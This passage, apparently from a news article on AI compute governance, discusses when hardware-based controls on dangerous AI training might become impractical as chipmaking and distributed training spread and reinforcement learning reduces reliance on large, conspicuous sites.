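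Better algorithms would gradually move dangerous training from the first situation to the second. Ansari suggests that the spread of chipmaking and distributed training could make hardware controls impractical sometime between 2032 and 2036, though these dates are little more than guesses. If developers had started work on built-in controls in 2026, they would have become widespread between about 2032 and 2034. Reinforcement learning could shorten the time available. Heim and Pilz's argument relies on large sites and conspicuous fibre links, and a developer that uses most of its compute to generate attempts needs fewer of both. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that nobody yet understood this kind of training well enough to say how much difference it would make.
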